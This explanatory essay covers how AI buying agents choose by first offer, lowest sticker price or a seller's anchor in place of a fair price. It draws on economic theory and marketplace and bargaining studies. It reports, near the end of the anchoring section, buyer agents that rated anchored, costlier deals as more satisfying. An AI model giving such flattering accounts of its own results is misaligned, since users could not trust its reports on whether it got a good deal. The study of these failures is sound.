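# How AI buying agents replace a fair price with the lowest price or the first offer

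## What a fair price is, and what an agent may use in its place

A buyer agent is a language model that searches for goods, bargains over them or pays for them on a user's behalf. A user might ask for "a decent printer at a fair price", and the agent turns that request into searches, messages to sellers and eventually a purchase. Theologians, economists and psychologists define a fair price differently. The user may have more than one of their definitions in mind, and may also care about things other than fairness, such as the printer's running costs.

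The agent has to act on something it can work out from the information available to it. Its operative criterion is the rule that best predicts its choices, regardless of its instructions or stated reasons. Experiments with AI buyers have found criteria much simpler than fairness: the first proposal, the seller's opening figure, the user's budget, and the lowest visible price. Judging how far any of these falls short requires some idea of what a fair price would be, and a numerical example helps.

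### Three offers for a printer

Suppose a user will pay at most $250 for a printer and expects to print 5,000 pages on it. Three offers arrive, starting with offer A.

| Offer | Sticker price | Delivery | Toner for 5,000 pages | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (arrives first) | $230 | none | $150, at 3 cents a page | $380 |
| B | $180 | $35 | $250, at 5 cents a page | $465 |
| C (from the shop that repaired the user's last printer) | $210 | none | $150, at 3 cents a page | $360 |

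Total cost means everything the user will pay because of the purchase. Here that is the price, delivery and toner; for other goods it could include fees, electricity or an early replacement. An agent that takes the first offer buys A, one that picks the lowest sticker price buys B, and one that compares total costs buys C. B has the highest total cost of the three by $85. All three offers are within the $250 budget, so checking the budget doesn't help the agent choose. Even before toner, B costs more than C once delivery is included ($215 against $210). B is cheaper than A only for someone who will print fewer than 750 pages.

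A reservation price is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would take. Shop C paid $170 for the printer. If that is its reservation price and the user's is $250, economists call the $80 difference the surplus, and the agreed price divides it between them. At $210, the user and the shop get $40 each.

A user's budget is not quite the same as their reservation price. If a user has offer A at $230, with the same toner cost, and cares only about money, they should reject any price above $230 from shop C, even if their budget allows it. The surplus is then $60, and an even split gives a price of $200. A price of $210 splits the surplus evenly only if the user's stated limit is their true walk-away point, and an agent that assumes this is simplifying the problem.

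### Four accounts of a fair price

The oldest of the four is the just price. Thomas Aquinas set it out in the thirteenth century in his *Summa Theologiae*, in *Question 77. Cheating, which is committed in buying and selling* (New Advent's English translation). He argued that buying and selling exist for the benefit of both sides, so a contract should not burden one side more than the other, and the price should equal what the thing is worth. Buying a thing for less than its worth is therefore as unjust as selling it for more. Aquinas took from Augustine the example of a man who paid the just price for a book although the seller, through ignorance, had asked for less. A seller who will suffer by parting with the thing may charge for that loss, but may not raise the price because the buyer needs it badly, since the need is the buyer's and "no man should sell what is not his".

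Aquinas wrote that the just price rests on an estimate rather than an exact calculation, and that a slight departure from it does no injustice. He also allowed traders a moderate gain. Theologians of the School of Salamanca, in sixteenth-century Spain, held that the estimate comes from the common estimation of the people. Luis Saravia de la Calle wrote in 1544 that the just price arises from the abundance or scarcity of goods, merchants and money, and that those who calculate it from the seller's costs and labour are greatly in error. Gems, falcons and ancient paintings have neither a legal price nor a common one, so Lessius treated them as a separate problem in *On Buying and Selling*, a Jesuit treatise of 1605. Januard (2021), in *Risky exchanges*, finds that Aquinas had already drawn a related distinction between the price as a norm, the price in the market and the price in a single exchange.

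The idea of common estimation leads easily to that of the competitive market price, the price a good fetches where there are many buyers and sellers and none of them can move it alone. This account is very practical for an agent, which can look prices up. It works less well where there are few sellers or their offers are not quite the same. The three printer shops quote from $180 to $230 for machines with different toner costs and delivery terms, so an agent would have to decide which of those differences to count before it could report "the market price" of the printer.

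An even split of the surplus comes from the theory of bargaining. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) derives a solution from a few general assumptions about how two people behave when both can gain from a deal. If both sides simply value money, the solution is the price that makes the product of their two gains as large as possible. For the printer, with p as the price, that product is (250 − p) × (p − 170). It peaks at p = 210, where it is 40 × 40 = 1,600, compared with 20 × 60 = 1,200 at $230. The shares are equal because of symmetry. If nothing in the problem distinguishes the two bargainers, nothing justifies giving one of them more. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, also gets an equal split, because in his model whoever has the bigger share loses more if the talks fail and so has less reason to be tough. But his model yields an uneven split once one side has more bargaining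 strength, and it is hard to see why strength should make the uneven price fair. The even split is therefore fragile as a prediction, but it has support outside theory as a standard of fairness, as the ultimatum game shows. In that game one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A selfish proposer facing a selfish responder should offer a token amount, but many proposers offer half, and responders sometimes turn down money, as *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) recounts. In that paper's own version of the game, most participants would give up $2 rather than accept an unfair division of $10.

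That paper mainly reports telephone surveys about what people think firms may fairly do. Between May 1984 and July 1985, the researchers described short scenarios to randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver, usually about a hundred per question. In one, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm; 82% called this unfair. In another, a shortage raises the wholesale price of lettuce, and a grocer who has paid 30 cents a head more than usual adds 30 cents to the retail price; 79% found that acceptable. Customers lose in both scenarios, but the hardware store profits from their loss, while the grocer only avoids a loss of his own.

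Kahneman and colleagues called the principle behind such answers dual entitlement. The customer is entitled to the terms of a reference transaction, usually the last price paid or the posted price, or for a new customer the going competitive price. The firm is entitled to its reference profit, and may raise the price to protect that profit but not merely because it can. The researchers were describing what most people think is fair, without claiming that most people are right. They pointed out that a price becomes a reference because it is normal, even if it is not just. Terms that seem unfair at first can become the reference in time. Herz and Taubinsky (2018) also study market experience as the source of the reference point in *What Makes a Price Fair?*.

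At $210, the printer from shop C looks fair on most of these accounts, but they disagree once circumstances change. Suppose $210 is the shop's usual price, and the user's old printer dies the night before a deadline, so the user would now pay up to $290. The midpoint of the surplus moves from $210 to $230. An even split therefore rewards the shop for the user's bad luck, which Aquinas ruled out. Similarly, 91% of the Canadian respondents thought it unfair for a landlord to raise the rent by $40 a month after learning that the tenant had taken a job nearby and was unlikely to move.

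Suppose instead that the shop's own cost rises from $170 to $200. An even split puts the price at $225, so the two sides share the increase. Under dual entitlement, the shop may pass on all $30 and charge $240. If the cost falls to $130, an even split lowers the price to $190. When respondents were asked about a factory that kept its price the same after its cost of making a table fell by $20, 53% found that acceptable and 47% did not. "Get me a fair price" could therefore mean several different prices, which can be $20 or $50 apart on a $210 printer.

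### Seller, user, running costs and the next purchase

It is worth keeping apart some things that the one word "fair" tends to cover.

Fairness to the user depends on how the seller uses an advantage. If an agent reveals that the user can pay up to $250 and the shop then asks for $249, the user is in much the same position as the tenant with the new job. The shop has treated the user badly, even though the price is within budget.

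Fairness to the seller concerns how hard the agent should push. An agent that talked shop C down to $172 would bring the total cost to $322 and leave the shop with $2. If only the user's money counts, that is a better result than $210. Most of the survey questions concern firms that sell, so they give little direct guidance on how hard buyers may push. The exceptions are the questions about employers, who buy labour. Of the respondents Kahneman and colleagues asked, 83% thought it unfair for a shop to cut an employee's pay from $9 an hour to $7 because others would now do the job for that, although 73% accepted paying $7 to a replacement. And 64% thought it unfair for a manager to ask four qualified candidates for the lowest salary each would take and hire the cheapest. A buying agent follows the same procedure when it collects bids. A wage matters more to a worker than the sale of one printer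 does to a shop, so the percentages probably do not apply directly to such purchases, but they show that people hold buyers to some standard of fairness.

Total cost can be calculated without judging whether a price is fair. Shop B may be charging a fair price for its printer, with a reasonable margin and a clearly stated delivery fee, but it is still the wrong printer for someone with 5,000 pages to print.

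A continuing relationship with a seller has a value of its own, since the shop that repaired the last printer may repair the next one. The surveys suggest that unfair pricing can end such a relationship, as 68% said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. But fairness to the seller is more than an investment in future dealings. Asked what most people tip on a $10 restaurant meal, respondents guessed $1.28 at a place the diner visits often and $1.27 in a city the diner doesn't expect to visit again, so they evidently thought that people behave decently even when they don't expect to return.

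In the printer example, shop C has the lowest total cost and also offers the even split and the existing relationship, so an agent that picks C could be responding to any of the three. Changing C's price helps to separate them. At $232, C's total is $382, which is $2 more than A's, so an agent that still chooses C must be giving weight to something besides total cost. If the agent keeps choosing C until C's price reaches $245 and then switches to A, whatever else it valued in C was worth about $15 to it. That $15 is a price-equivalent, the price difference that would change an agent's choices as much as some other feature of an offer does. The same method can put a dollar figure on an offer's arriving first.

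### Answering an easier question

A buyer that chooses A or B with all the numbers in front of it fails in a way similar to one psychologists have studied in people for fifty years. *Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002) calls the general mechanism attribute substitution. Someone sets out to judge one property of a thing, the target attribute, but instead judges another that comes more readily to mind, without noticing the switch. *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2003) illustrates this with a survey that asked college students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had last month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. Kahneman interprets this as students reporting on their love lives, which they had just been thinking about, when the survey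 asked about their lives in general. For a buyer, the corresponding switch would be from judging whether a price is fair to judging whether it is the lowest.

Total cost may be especially hard to judge because it is a sum. Kahneman argues that people take in the typical member of a set almost automatically but have to work to get the total. In one experiment he describes, traders bid an average of $4.05 for a set of ten sports cards in good condition, while other traders bid $1.82 for the same ten cards plus three in poor condition. The extra cards lowered the average quality, and the bids fell with it. When each trader saw both sets together, the mistake disappeared and the larger set drew the higher bids, $3.32 against $2.89. The experiment didn't test running costs, but it suggests that it matters whether a buyer sees offers side by side or one at a time. Kahneman adds that people correct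 such errors mainly when something in the situation points to the neglected factor. A line in the listing that reads "toner: 5 cents a page" might be enough for one buyer and not for another.

It is harder to tell whether the concept fits a language model, because attribute substitution is a claim about what goes on in a mind, including what the mind fails to notice, and a list of purchases cannot establish that. The theory has drawn criticism even as an account of people. *Yet Another Look at the Heuristics and Biases Approach* (Keren and Teigen, 2004) reports the complaint that the proposed shortcuts are too vague to test readily, and notes that it was long unclear whether people apply them deliberately or automatically. Looking for an operative criterion is a more modest aim, because it requires only evidence of choices. And if an agent buys B because its instructions were to find the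 lowest price, whoever wrote the instructions made the substitution, not the agent.

In his Nobel lecture, the economist Herbert Simon (1978) recalled a 1930s study of playgrounds in Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two agencies agreed on the programme's aims but quarrelled constantly over how to divide the money between upkeep and play supervision. They could not measure how much an extra dollar spent on either contributed to their shared aim, so each judged by a smaller goal that it could see. Simon thought people very generally make hard decisions manageable in this way, by replacing an abstract goal with a tangible one whose achievement they can observe and measure. Replacing "a fair price" with "under $250" is an example.

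Simon's other device was satisficing. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he criticised the textbook model of a chooser who knows the options and can calculate which is best. A satisficer has an aspiration level, looks at options as they turn up, and takes the first that meets that level. With experience, the level rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. The term has since spread through two largely unconnected literatures, according to Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), but the original sense is the one that suits a buyer agent. With an aspiration of "a working printer for $250 or less", the agent sees A, stops and never learns about C.

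Buying A can be reasonable because search takes time and computation. If finding and vetting C took more than $20 worth of effort, A was the right purchase. Simon also observed that one can settle for less than the best either by finding a satisfactory option in a realistic picture of the world or by finding the best option in a simplified one. The agent that buys B does the second, since B would be the best option if the sticker price were the only cost.

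Anchoring is the pull of an early number on later judgements and offers. In the classic demonstration, retold in Read the Sequences' *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median answer was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Expertise does not remove the effect. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that judges sentencing the same crime gave almost 8 months more in prison after considering a demand for 34 months than after considering a demand for 12. This happened even though the demands came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor.

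Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, a price can carry information. Keren and Teigen imagine the owner of an old car who asks for $5,000 after an offer of $2,000, but would have asked for $7,000 after an offer of $4,000. Some of that difference is reasonable, since a real buyer's offer is evidence of what the car will sell for. Researchers disagree about how anchors work. People may start from the anchor and adjust too little, or the anchor may bring to mind facts that fit it. For a buyer agent, the practical difficulty is telling a sensible response to a seller's opening price from an excessive one. If shop C opened at $240 and the agent settled at $228, the opening price might have pulled the agent's estimate up, or the agent might have taken it as a sign that the shop's costs were high. An experimenter can test which explanation is right by varying the opening price while showing the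 agent that the shop's cost stays at $170.

An agent's choice can be ambiguous in the same way. An agent that buys A may have stopped at the first offer under $250. It may have looked at all three offers and still favoured the first to arrive. This is first-proposal bias, the tendency to choose the earliest offer more often than its merits explain. Or it may have treated the budget as a sum to spend, since A's price is closest to $250. If the offers arrive in reverse order, an agent that treats the budget this way still buys A, while the other two buy whichever offer now comes first. A record of whether the agent looked at the later offers before it paid would distinguish those two.

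## Taking the first proposal: Microsoft's simulated marketplace

Much of the evidence that buyer agents take the first offer comes from a simulated market in which language models do all the buying and selling. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe how they built this market and what happened when they ran it. Most of them work at Microsoft, which published the software in October 2025 for other researchers to use.

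### How the market works

Every customer and business in the market is fictional, and each has an agent. In one version the customers want a meal from a Mexican restaurant, and in the other they want work from a contractor. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities. The paper's sample customer, Alice Babel, wants a Crispy Flautas Plate from somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. At the start her agent has no information about which restaurants offer all this or what they charge, and the restaurants' agents have none about what she wants or can pay.

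Alice's agent begins with a search, which returns some restaurants' names and short descriptions. It can then write to any of them to ask about the menu or seating. A restaurant's agent replies in ordinary text, and when it is ready to sell, it sends an order proposal, a structured offer that lists the dishes, quantities and prices. Alice's agent has to fetch its new messages. After each fetch, it can write to more restaurants, fetch again, or pay for one of the proposals it has. By default, a search returns ten results and an agent may take up to 100 steps, according to Microsoft's *run* documentation page.

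The researchers ran a small market of 33 customers and 99 businesses and a medium one of 100 customers and 300 businesses, both with three businesses per customer. For each customer, they created restaurants that serve everything the customer wants, added other dishes to the menus, set the prices at random, and gave only some of the restaurants the right amenities. They also made sure that no customer's order was part of another customer's order, so a restaurant built for someone else can't fill Alice's. As a result, only about three of the 300 restaurants in the medium market have her dishes, and not all of those have live music.

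### A score that counts only the customer's money

The score for each purchase is the customer's utility in dollars:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. Value is how much having the whole request met is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. Suppose three restaurants serve flautas and the average price is $11, so Alice's value is $22.

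| Restaurant | Price | Meets all requirements? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | yes | 22 − 10 = $12 |
| Second | $13 | yes | 22 − 13 = $9 |
| Third | $8 | no live music | 0 − 8 = −$8 |

The cheapest restaurant is by far the worst choice. An agent that picked one of the three at random would average $4.33, while an agent that took the first one to meet all the requirements would average $10.50 if the restaurants replied in random order. The study's main measure, consumer welfare, is the sum of these scores over all completed purchases.

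The researchers set the customer's value at double the average price, so that a customer who pays the average gains as much as the restaurant takes in, here $11. The restaurant's $11 is revenue rather than profit, so the equal amounts don't show an even split. The restaurants have menus, prices and amenities but no costs, so they have no reservation price and there is no surplus to divide. The market also keeps no history, so goodwill is worth nothing in it.

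The agents' instructions matched the score. Each agent had the average price of the items and was told to maximise utility by finding a business that met all the requirements at the lowest price. Every dollar off the price added a dollar to the score, regardless of the effect on the restaurant. The researchers had therefore replaced a fair price with the lowest price before any agent made a choice. They found that the agents didn't reliably get the lowest price either.

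### The order in which proposals arrive

The buying agents chose the first proposal to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, and hardly ever chose the third. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's blog post about the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o took the first proposal every time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 93.3% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7% of the time. The preference was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose first proposals 60% of the time and third proposals 13.3% of the time.

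Bansal and colleagues report that responding first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5's figures give a 14-fold advantage, but GPT-4.1's figures with contractors give only a 4.5-fold one. All these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each is probably based on about fifteen purchases. An agent choosing at random among three proposals would take the first in nine or more of fifteen purchases about 3% of the time. So even GPT-4.1's preference for the first proposal is probably real, though its size is very uncertain.

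The paper doesn't state whether the proposals in the arrival test were identical or differed in price or quality, so it's unclear whether the preference for the first one harmed users. In a separate test of listing order, the researchers used three identical businesses and changed only their positions in the search results. If the proposals in the arrival test were also identical, an agent that took the first one lost nothing and saved some messages. That would still count as first-proposal bias, but a harmless case of it. The paper's abstract describes an advantage for "response speed over quality", which only a test in which a better proposal arrived later could establish.

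Such a test would be easy to run, and making the later proposals steadily cheaper would show how large a discount offsets the advantage of arriving first. But if the agent pays before the second proposal arrives, no discount will change its choice, because it never sees the discount. In a talk on *Magentic Marketplace*, Gagan Bansal said that the agents "never even looked at the alternatives", which suggests that this is what happened.

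The listing test fits that account. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about equally among the three positions, so they don't seem to favour whatever comes first in general. A small model, Qwen3-4B, leaned towards the last position. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) found something similar with newer models. It gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels, showing all the options at once, and then repeated each choice with the order swapped. Only five models, all small or weak, chose the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves, although one of them still chose the first-listed hotel about 81% of the time. Models that compare offers well on one screen may still fail to wait for offers that arrive one at a time.

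### Short lists and long lists

The welfare results are better evidence of harm, because the businesses in those runs did differ in price and amenities. In the perfect search condition, each agent received the three best matches for its customer's request and only had to question them and choose. Here, however, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total welfare. They also beat a rule that picks at random among the businesses meeting every requirement, the rule that would average $10.50 with Alice's restaurants. Unless the cheaper businesses happened to answer first, these agents can't simply have paid whoever answered first. They must have compared prices somewhere, perhaps in the text messages that came before the proposals.

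Agents did less well with a more realistic search, in which they wrote their own queries and worked through pages of ten results. The commercial models still did better than picking at random among businesses with the right menu, or picking the cheapest of those businesses without checking the amenities.

The researchers then raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, and welfare fell for every model. The totals below are for 100 customers ordering Mexican food, and the best possible total is about $2,200.

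| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 | about 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 | about 21% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | $2,000 | $1,100 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 | 65.4% |

The exact percentages come from the paper and the rounded totals from Microsoft, so the two don't match perfectly. For GPT-5, the blog post gives a final total of $1,400 in its text but about $1,100 in its chart, and only the chart fits the paper's 44%. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning at the minimum setting, so its result is weak evidence of how it would perform with more reasoning.

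Bansal and colleagues call this a paradox of choice, though nearly all the extra results were bad options, not the good alternatives the name suggests. Only about three restaurants can serve any one order, so about 97 of the 100 results are no use to the customer.

Overpaying is unlikely to explain losses as large as Claude Sonnet 4's. For Alice's score to fall by 65%, from $12 to about $4, she would have to pay nearly $18 for a dish that costs $11 on average. Buying the wrong thing lowers the score far more. If her agent pays $10 for an order that doesn't meet her requirements, the score drops from $12 to −$10. At that rate, wrong orders for slightly more than a third of customers would produce the whole loss. Purchases that never went through would also lower the total, since they score zero. Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer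 wanted, which also suggests that wrong orders contributed to the loss.

The paper describes the agents as "satisficing with the first acceptable offer". That may give them too much credit when the lists are long. A satisficer rejects offers below its threshold, and Alice's threshold includes live music. An agent that pays a restaurant without it either didn't check for live music or checked badly.

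Contacting more sellers didn't solve the problem. With 100 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent more than 110 messages per customer, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o sent about 15 or fewer, and Gemini still lost about a fifth of its welfare. An agent that asks a hundred restaurants and then pays the first to send a proposal is still choosing by speed of reply. Bansal and colleagues hypothesize that writing to more unsuitable businesses makes the early proposals more likely to be poor, and that the agents lean towards those early proposals. They also suspect that the amount of text in front of the model makes things worse. Holding back every proposal until all of them had arrived would have helped to separate the two causes.

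Later work on long lists suggests that the amount of text matters less than the number of options to compare. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave mostly open-weight models questions with one right answer among 5 to 160 candidates. The questions came from areas such as medical diagnosis and document ranking, not shopping. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of candidates grew. Adding thousands of words of irrelevant text without adding candidates did not produce the same decline, although one model's accuracy on the medical questions fell by up to 8.5 percentage points.

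They also found that on longer lists an early favourite became harder to dislodge, even when the right answer came later. Two changes raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points with 160 candidates. One was to compare candidates in small groups and then compare the winners. The other was to shuffle the list several times and pool the answers. So a model can read a long list to the end and still favour early options, because it is bad at comparing many things.

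### Why the instruction wasn't enough

The agents' instruction gave them a goal but no procedure. An agent can't identify the cheapest proposal until it has seen them all, and the goal didn't specify how many proposals Alice's agent should collect or how many were on their way. At each step, the agent could complete the job by paying. It also had the average price, so a $10 proposal for a dish that averaged $11 would look like a good deal even if another restaurant was about to offer $9.

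Messages and steps didn't reduce utility as the study measured it, so by that measure an agent that stopped searching early saved its user nothing.

Bansal and colleagues suspect a deeper limit in how language models handle decisions that unfold over time, because the pattern appears in both commercial and open models. This is weak evidence, since developers train all these models in broadly similar ways, and that training could produce a habit of finishing the task as soon as possible. They also call the pattern "anchoring on the first proposal", but the arrival test doesn't show that an early price influences a later judgement.

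### What newer models do

No one seems to have published a rerun of the marketplace on models from 2026, but newer experiments test parts of the same behaviour. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, is the closest. It uses nine imitation shopping sites that the researchers built. Each site can run in a neutral version or one that steers buyers towards certain products, for example through sponsored listings and slanted rankings. Each task has exactly one best product.

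On the hardest tasks, with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in 90% of the neutral runs while reasoning at high effort. In all 50 runs with the steering on, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the user's requirements but wasn't the best available, which is satisficing in the strict sense.

In a smaller experiment in the same study, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. An early position evidently changed how agents judged the product, as well as whether they noticed it. The effect of position may therefore be larger than early stopping alone would produce.

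Newer models resist steering better. On the general-retail site with steering on and low reasoning effort, GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 did so 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol 51.7%. At high effort, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 90% on these easier tasks. On the hardest tasks, giving the agent a procedure helped even more. Li and colleagues wrote a program that makes the agent establish the user's objective before browsing and verify its decision before buying, which raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success from 0% to 80%.

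Progress in bargaining looks less encouraging. Newer agents may have learned to keep negotiating after the first proposal, but they seem to gain little from it. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a buyer agent faces a single seller, whose opening price is always above the most the user would pay, so the agent has to bargain. GPT-4.1 was careless in 95% of these tasks, neither gathering information nor pushing for a better price. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mostly took the steps a competent negotiator would take, but still ended with a poor price in roughly 90% of tasks. On average, every model left nearly all the surplus to the seller.

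### Competing on speed

Bansal and colleagues warn that if buyer agents buy from whoever answers first, businesses would gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell. In Alice's case, the restaurant charging $13 could win by answering a second sooner than the one charging $10, and the cheaper restaurant would gain nothing by cutting its price to $9. The warning assumes that agents pass over better offers that arrive later. The sellers in this market also had no chance to learn or adapt, so the experiments don't show sellers racing to reply first.

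Microsoft describes its scoring as a starting point and asks other researchers for measures that better capture consumer welfare and fairness. A fairness measure would need at least each seller's costs. If the flautas Alice wants cost the restaurant $9 to make, the best-scoring proposal, at $10, gives her $12 of the $13 surplus and leaves the restaurant $1. The bargaining benchmark does set a reservation price for both sides, but it gives a buyer agent full marks for taking the entire surplus. Microsoft lists measures that account for rapport and long-term consequences as future work.

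## Staying near the seller's opening price: three bargaining studies

An agent that keeps bargaining after the first proposal may still stay near the seller's opening price. Suppose shop C opens at $240 instead of $220 for the same printer, and the agent ends up paying $222 instead of $212. Half of the $20 increase in the opening price passed into the final price. This share, the pass-through, is a convenient measure of how closely a buyer stays to the seller's opening price.

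### When a high opening price is informative

Some pass-through can be reasonable. Suppose the agent doesn't know what the printer cost shop C, and thinks $150 and $190 equally likely. Shops with the higher cost open at $240 in 80% of cases and at $220 in the rest, while shops with the lower cost do the reverse. An opening of $240 then makes the higher cost 80% likely, so the expected cost is $182. After an opening of $220, it is $158. If the user would pay up to $250, a price halfway between the expected cost and that maximum is $216 in the first case and $204 in the second. The openings differ by $20 and the sensible prices by $12, so a pass-through of 60% would involve no bias.

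The opening price can also be evidence of quality, if sellers of better printers tend to ask for more. But an agent learns nothing about cost from the opening price if it already knows the cost, or if every shop opens high regardless, and an agent that still pays more because the shop asked for more is anchoring.

Language models respond to anchors differently depending on how much other information they have. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that an anchor had no effect on typical answers to general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented quantities, where the anchor was the only information available, the answers were almost equal to it, which the paper suggests may be rational. People with partial knowledge usually rely partly on an anchor. A buyer agent also has partial information if it has a rough idea of what printers cost but not what this shop paid for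 this one, so neither result predicts how it will bargain.

### Sellers told to use anchoring

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models bargain over 161 items from a dataset of Craigslist listings. The seller had a target price and the buyer had a lower one. So that fewer negotiations would fail, the researchers told the buyer it could pay more if the item was really good or came with perks. They gave each agent a random personality, using adjectives linked to five standard traits such as agreeableness. They ran every item twice with different personalities, for a total of 322 negotiations in each of three conditions.

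In the first condition, neither side received advice about anchoring. In the second, the researchers explained the anchoring effect to the seller and told it to open above its target price. In the third, they also warned the buyer and suggested three defences: keeping its own target in mind, answering with a low counteroffer, and asking the seller to justify the price.

The researchers scored each deal by the buyer's utility. This is 1 if the buyer pays its target price and 0 if it pays a maximum set 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. For one apartment, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550, so the maximum was $2,244. The buyers never saw these maximums, so a negative score means that the buyer paid a poor price, not that it disobeyed an instruction. Each 0.1 drop in utility is a price increase of 7% of the gap between the two targets, or about $71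 for the apartment.

| Buyer | Utility with no anchoring advice | Drop when the seller used anchoring | Drop when the buyer was also warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning model) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

The first four models bargained against copies of themselves, while o1 faced GPT-4o and QwQ faced Qwen2.5. Every unwarned buyer paid more when the seller used anchoring. For GPT-4o, the increase was about 27% of the gap between the two targets, which would be $271 for the apartment, and its sellers got almost exactly their full target price on average. Cheap items strongly affect these averages. For a stool with targets of $13 and $15, one extra dollar lowers the buyer's utility by 0.71.

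Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, but without a warning this holds only for QwQ. The other reasoning model, o1, bargained better than GPT-4o, paying less in every condition, but it lost about as much to the seller's tactic when unwarned. Warnings helped all six models, removing about a sixth of GPT-4o's loss, half of o1's and all of QwQ's. The warnings came with bargaining advice, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing about the tactic. Personality made no measurable difference.

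The instruction to use anchoring "to gain an advantage" could make a seller tougher throughout the negotiation, which may explain part of the price increase regardless of how the buyer judged the opening price. In the apartment example, the seller without the instruction asked for $2,550, then $2,300, then $2,150, which the buyer accepted. With the instruction, the seller asked for $2,750, then $2,650, then $2,450, which the buyer also accepted. The opening price rose by $200 and the final price by $300, a pass-through of 150%, which is more than a pull towards the opening price can easily explain. The buyer bid $1,530 and then about $1,900 in both runs, but the seller with the instruction made a first concession of $100 instead of $250. This seller also raised the possibility of free utilities and a flexible lease, the kind of perks the buyer's instructions allowed it to pay for.

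After each negotiation, both agents filled in a questionnaire about the deal, the process and the relationship. In 32 of 50 cases the researchers examined closely, the GPT-4o buyer reported more satisfaction after the anchored negotiation, despite the higher price. The apartment buyer's ratings of the process and the relationship rose along with its rent. The researchers think a big concession from a high opening price looks like a success. The average differences were small (5.42 against 5.30 on a seven-point scale for the process), but a user would learn little by asking such an agent whether it had got a good deal.

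### A camera at $550 or $520

Aghazada and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*. It is part of AgoraBench, their set of simulated markets, which scores buyers partly by what people prefer in a deal. Two versions of the test differed only in the seller's opening price for a camera, $550 or $520, so pass-through can be calculated directly. In a third version, the buyer named a price first.

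| Buyer | Average deal, opening at $550 | Average deal, opening at $520 | Pass-through | Average deal, buyer speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | 42% | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | 49% | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | 18% | $485.60 |

When the opening price fell by $30, the average deal price for Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by $12.50, or about 42% of that drop. It fell by $14.80 (49%) for Gemini 1.0 Pro and by $5.40 (18%) for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

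These figures are rough because the benchmark uses ten negotiations per pairing. If individual deals varied by about $20 around their average, two averages of ten would typically differ by about $9 by chance. Gemini 1.5 Flash's $5.40 difference could then easily be noise, and the other two differences would be suggestive at best. All three differences are in the same direction, but that would happen by chance one time in four if the opening price had no effect.

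A buyer with a low pass-through can still be a poor bargainer. Gemini 1.5 Flash responded least to the opening price and paid the most. In the benchmark's sample camera negotiations, the seller's cost is $400 and the buyer's budget is $500, so an even split would be $450. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid slightly less than that against both opening prices. Gemini 1.5 Flash paid around $480 each time, so something other than the opening price was probably keeping its prices high.

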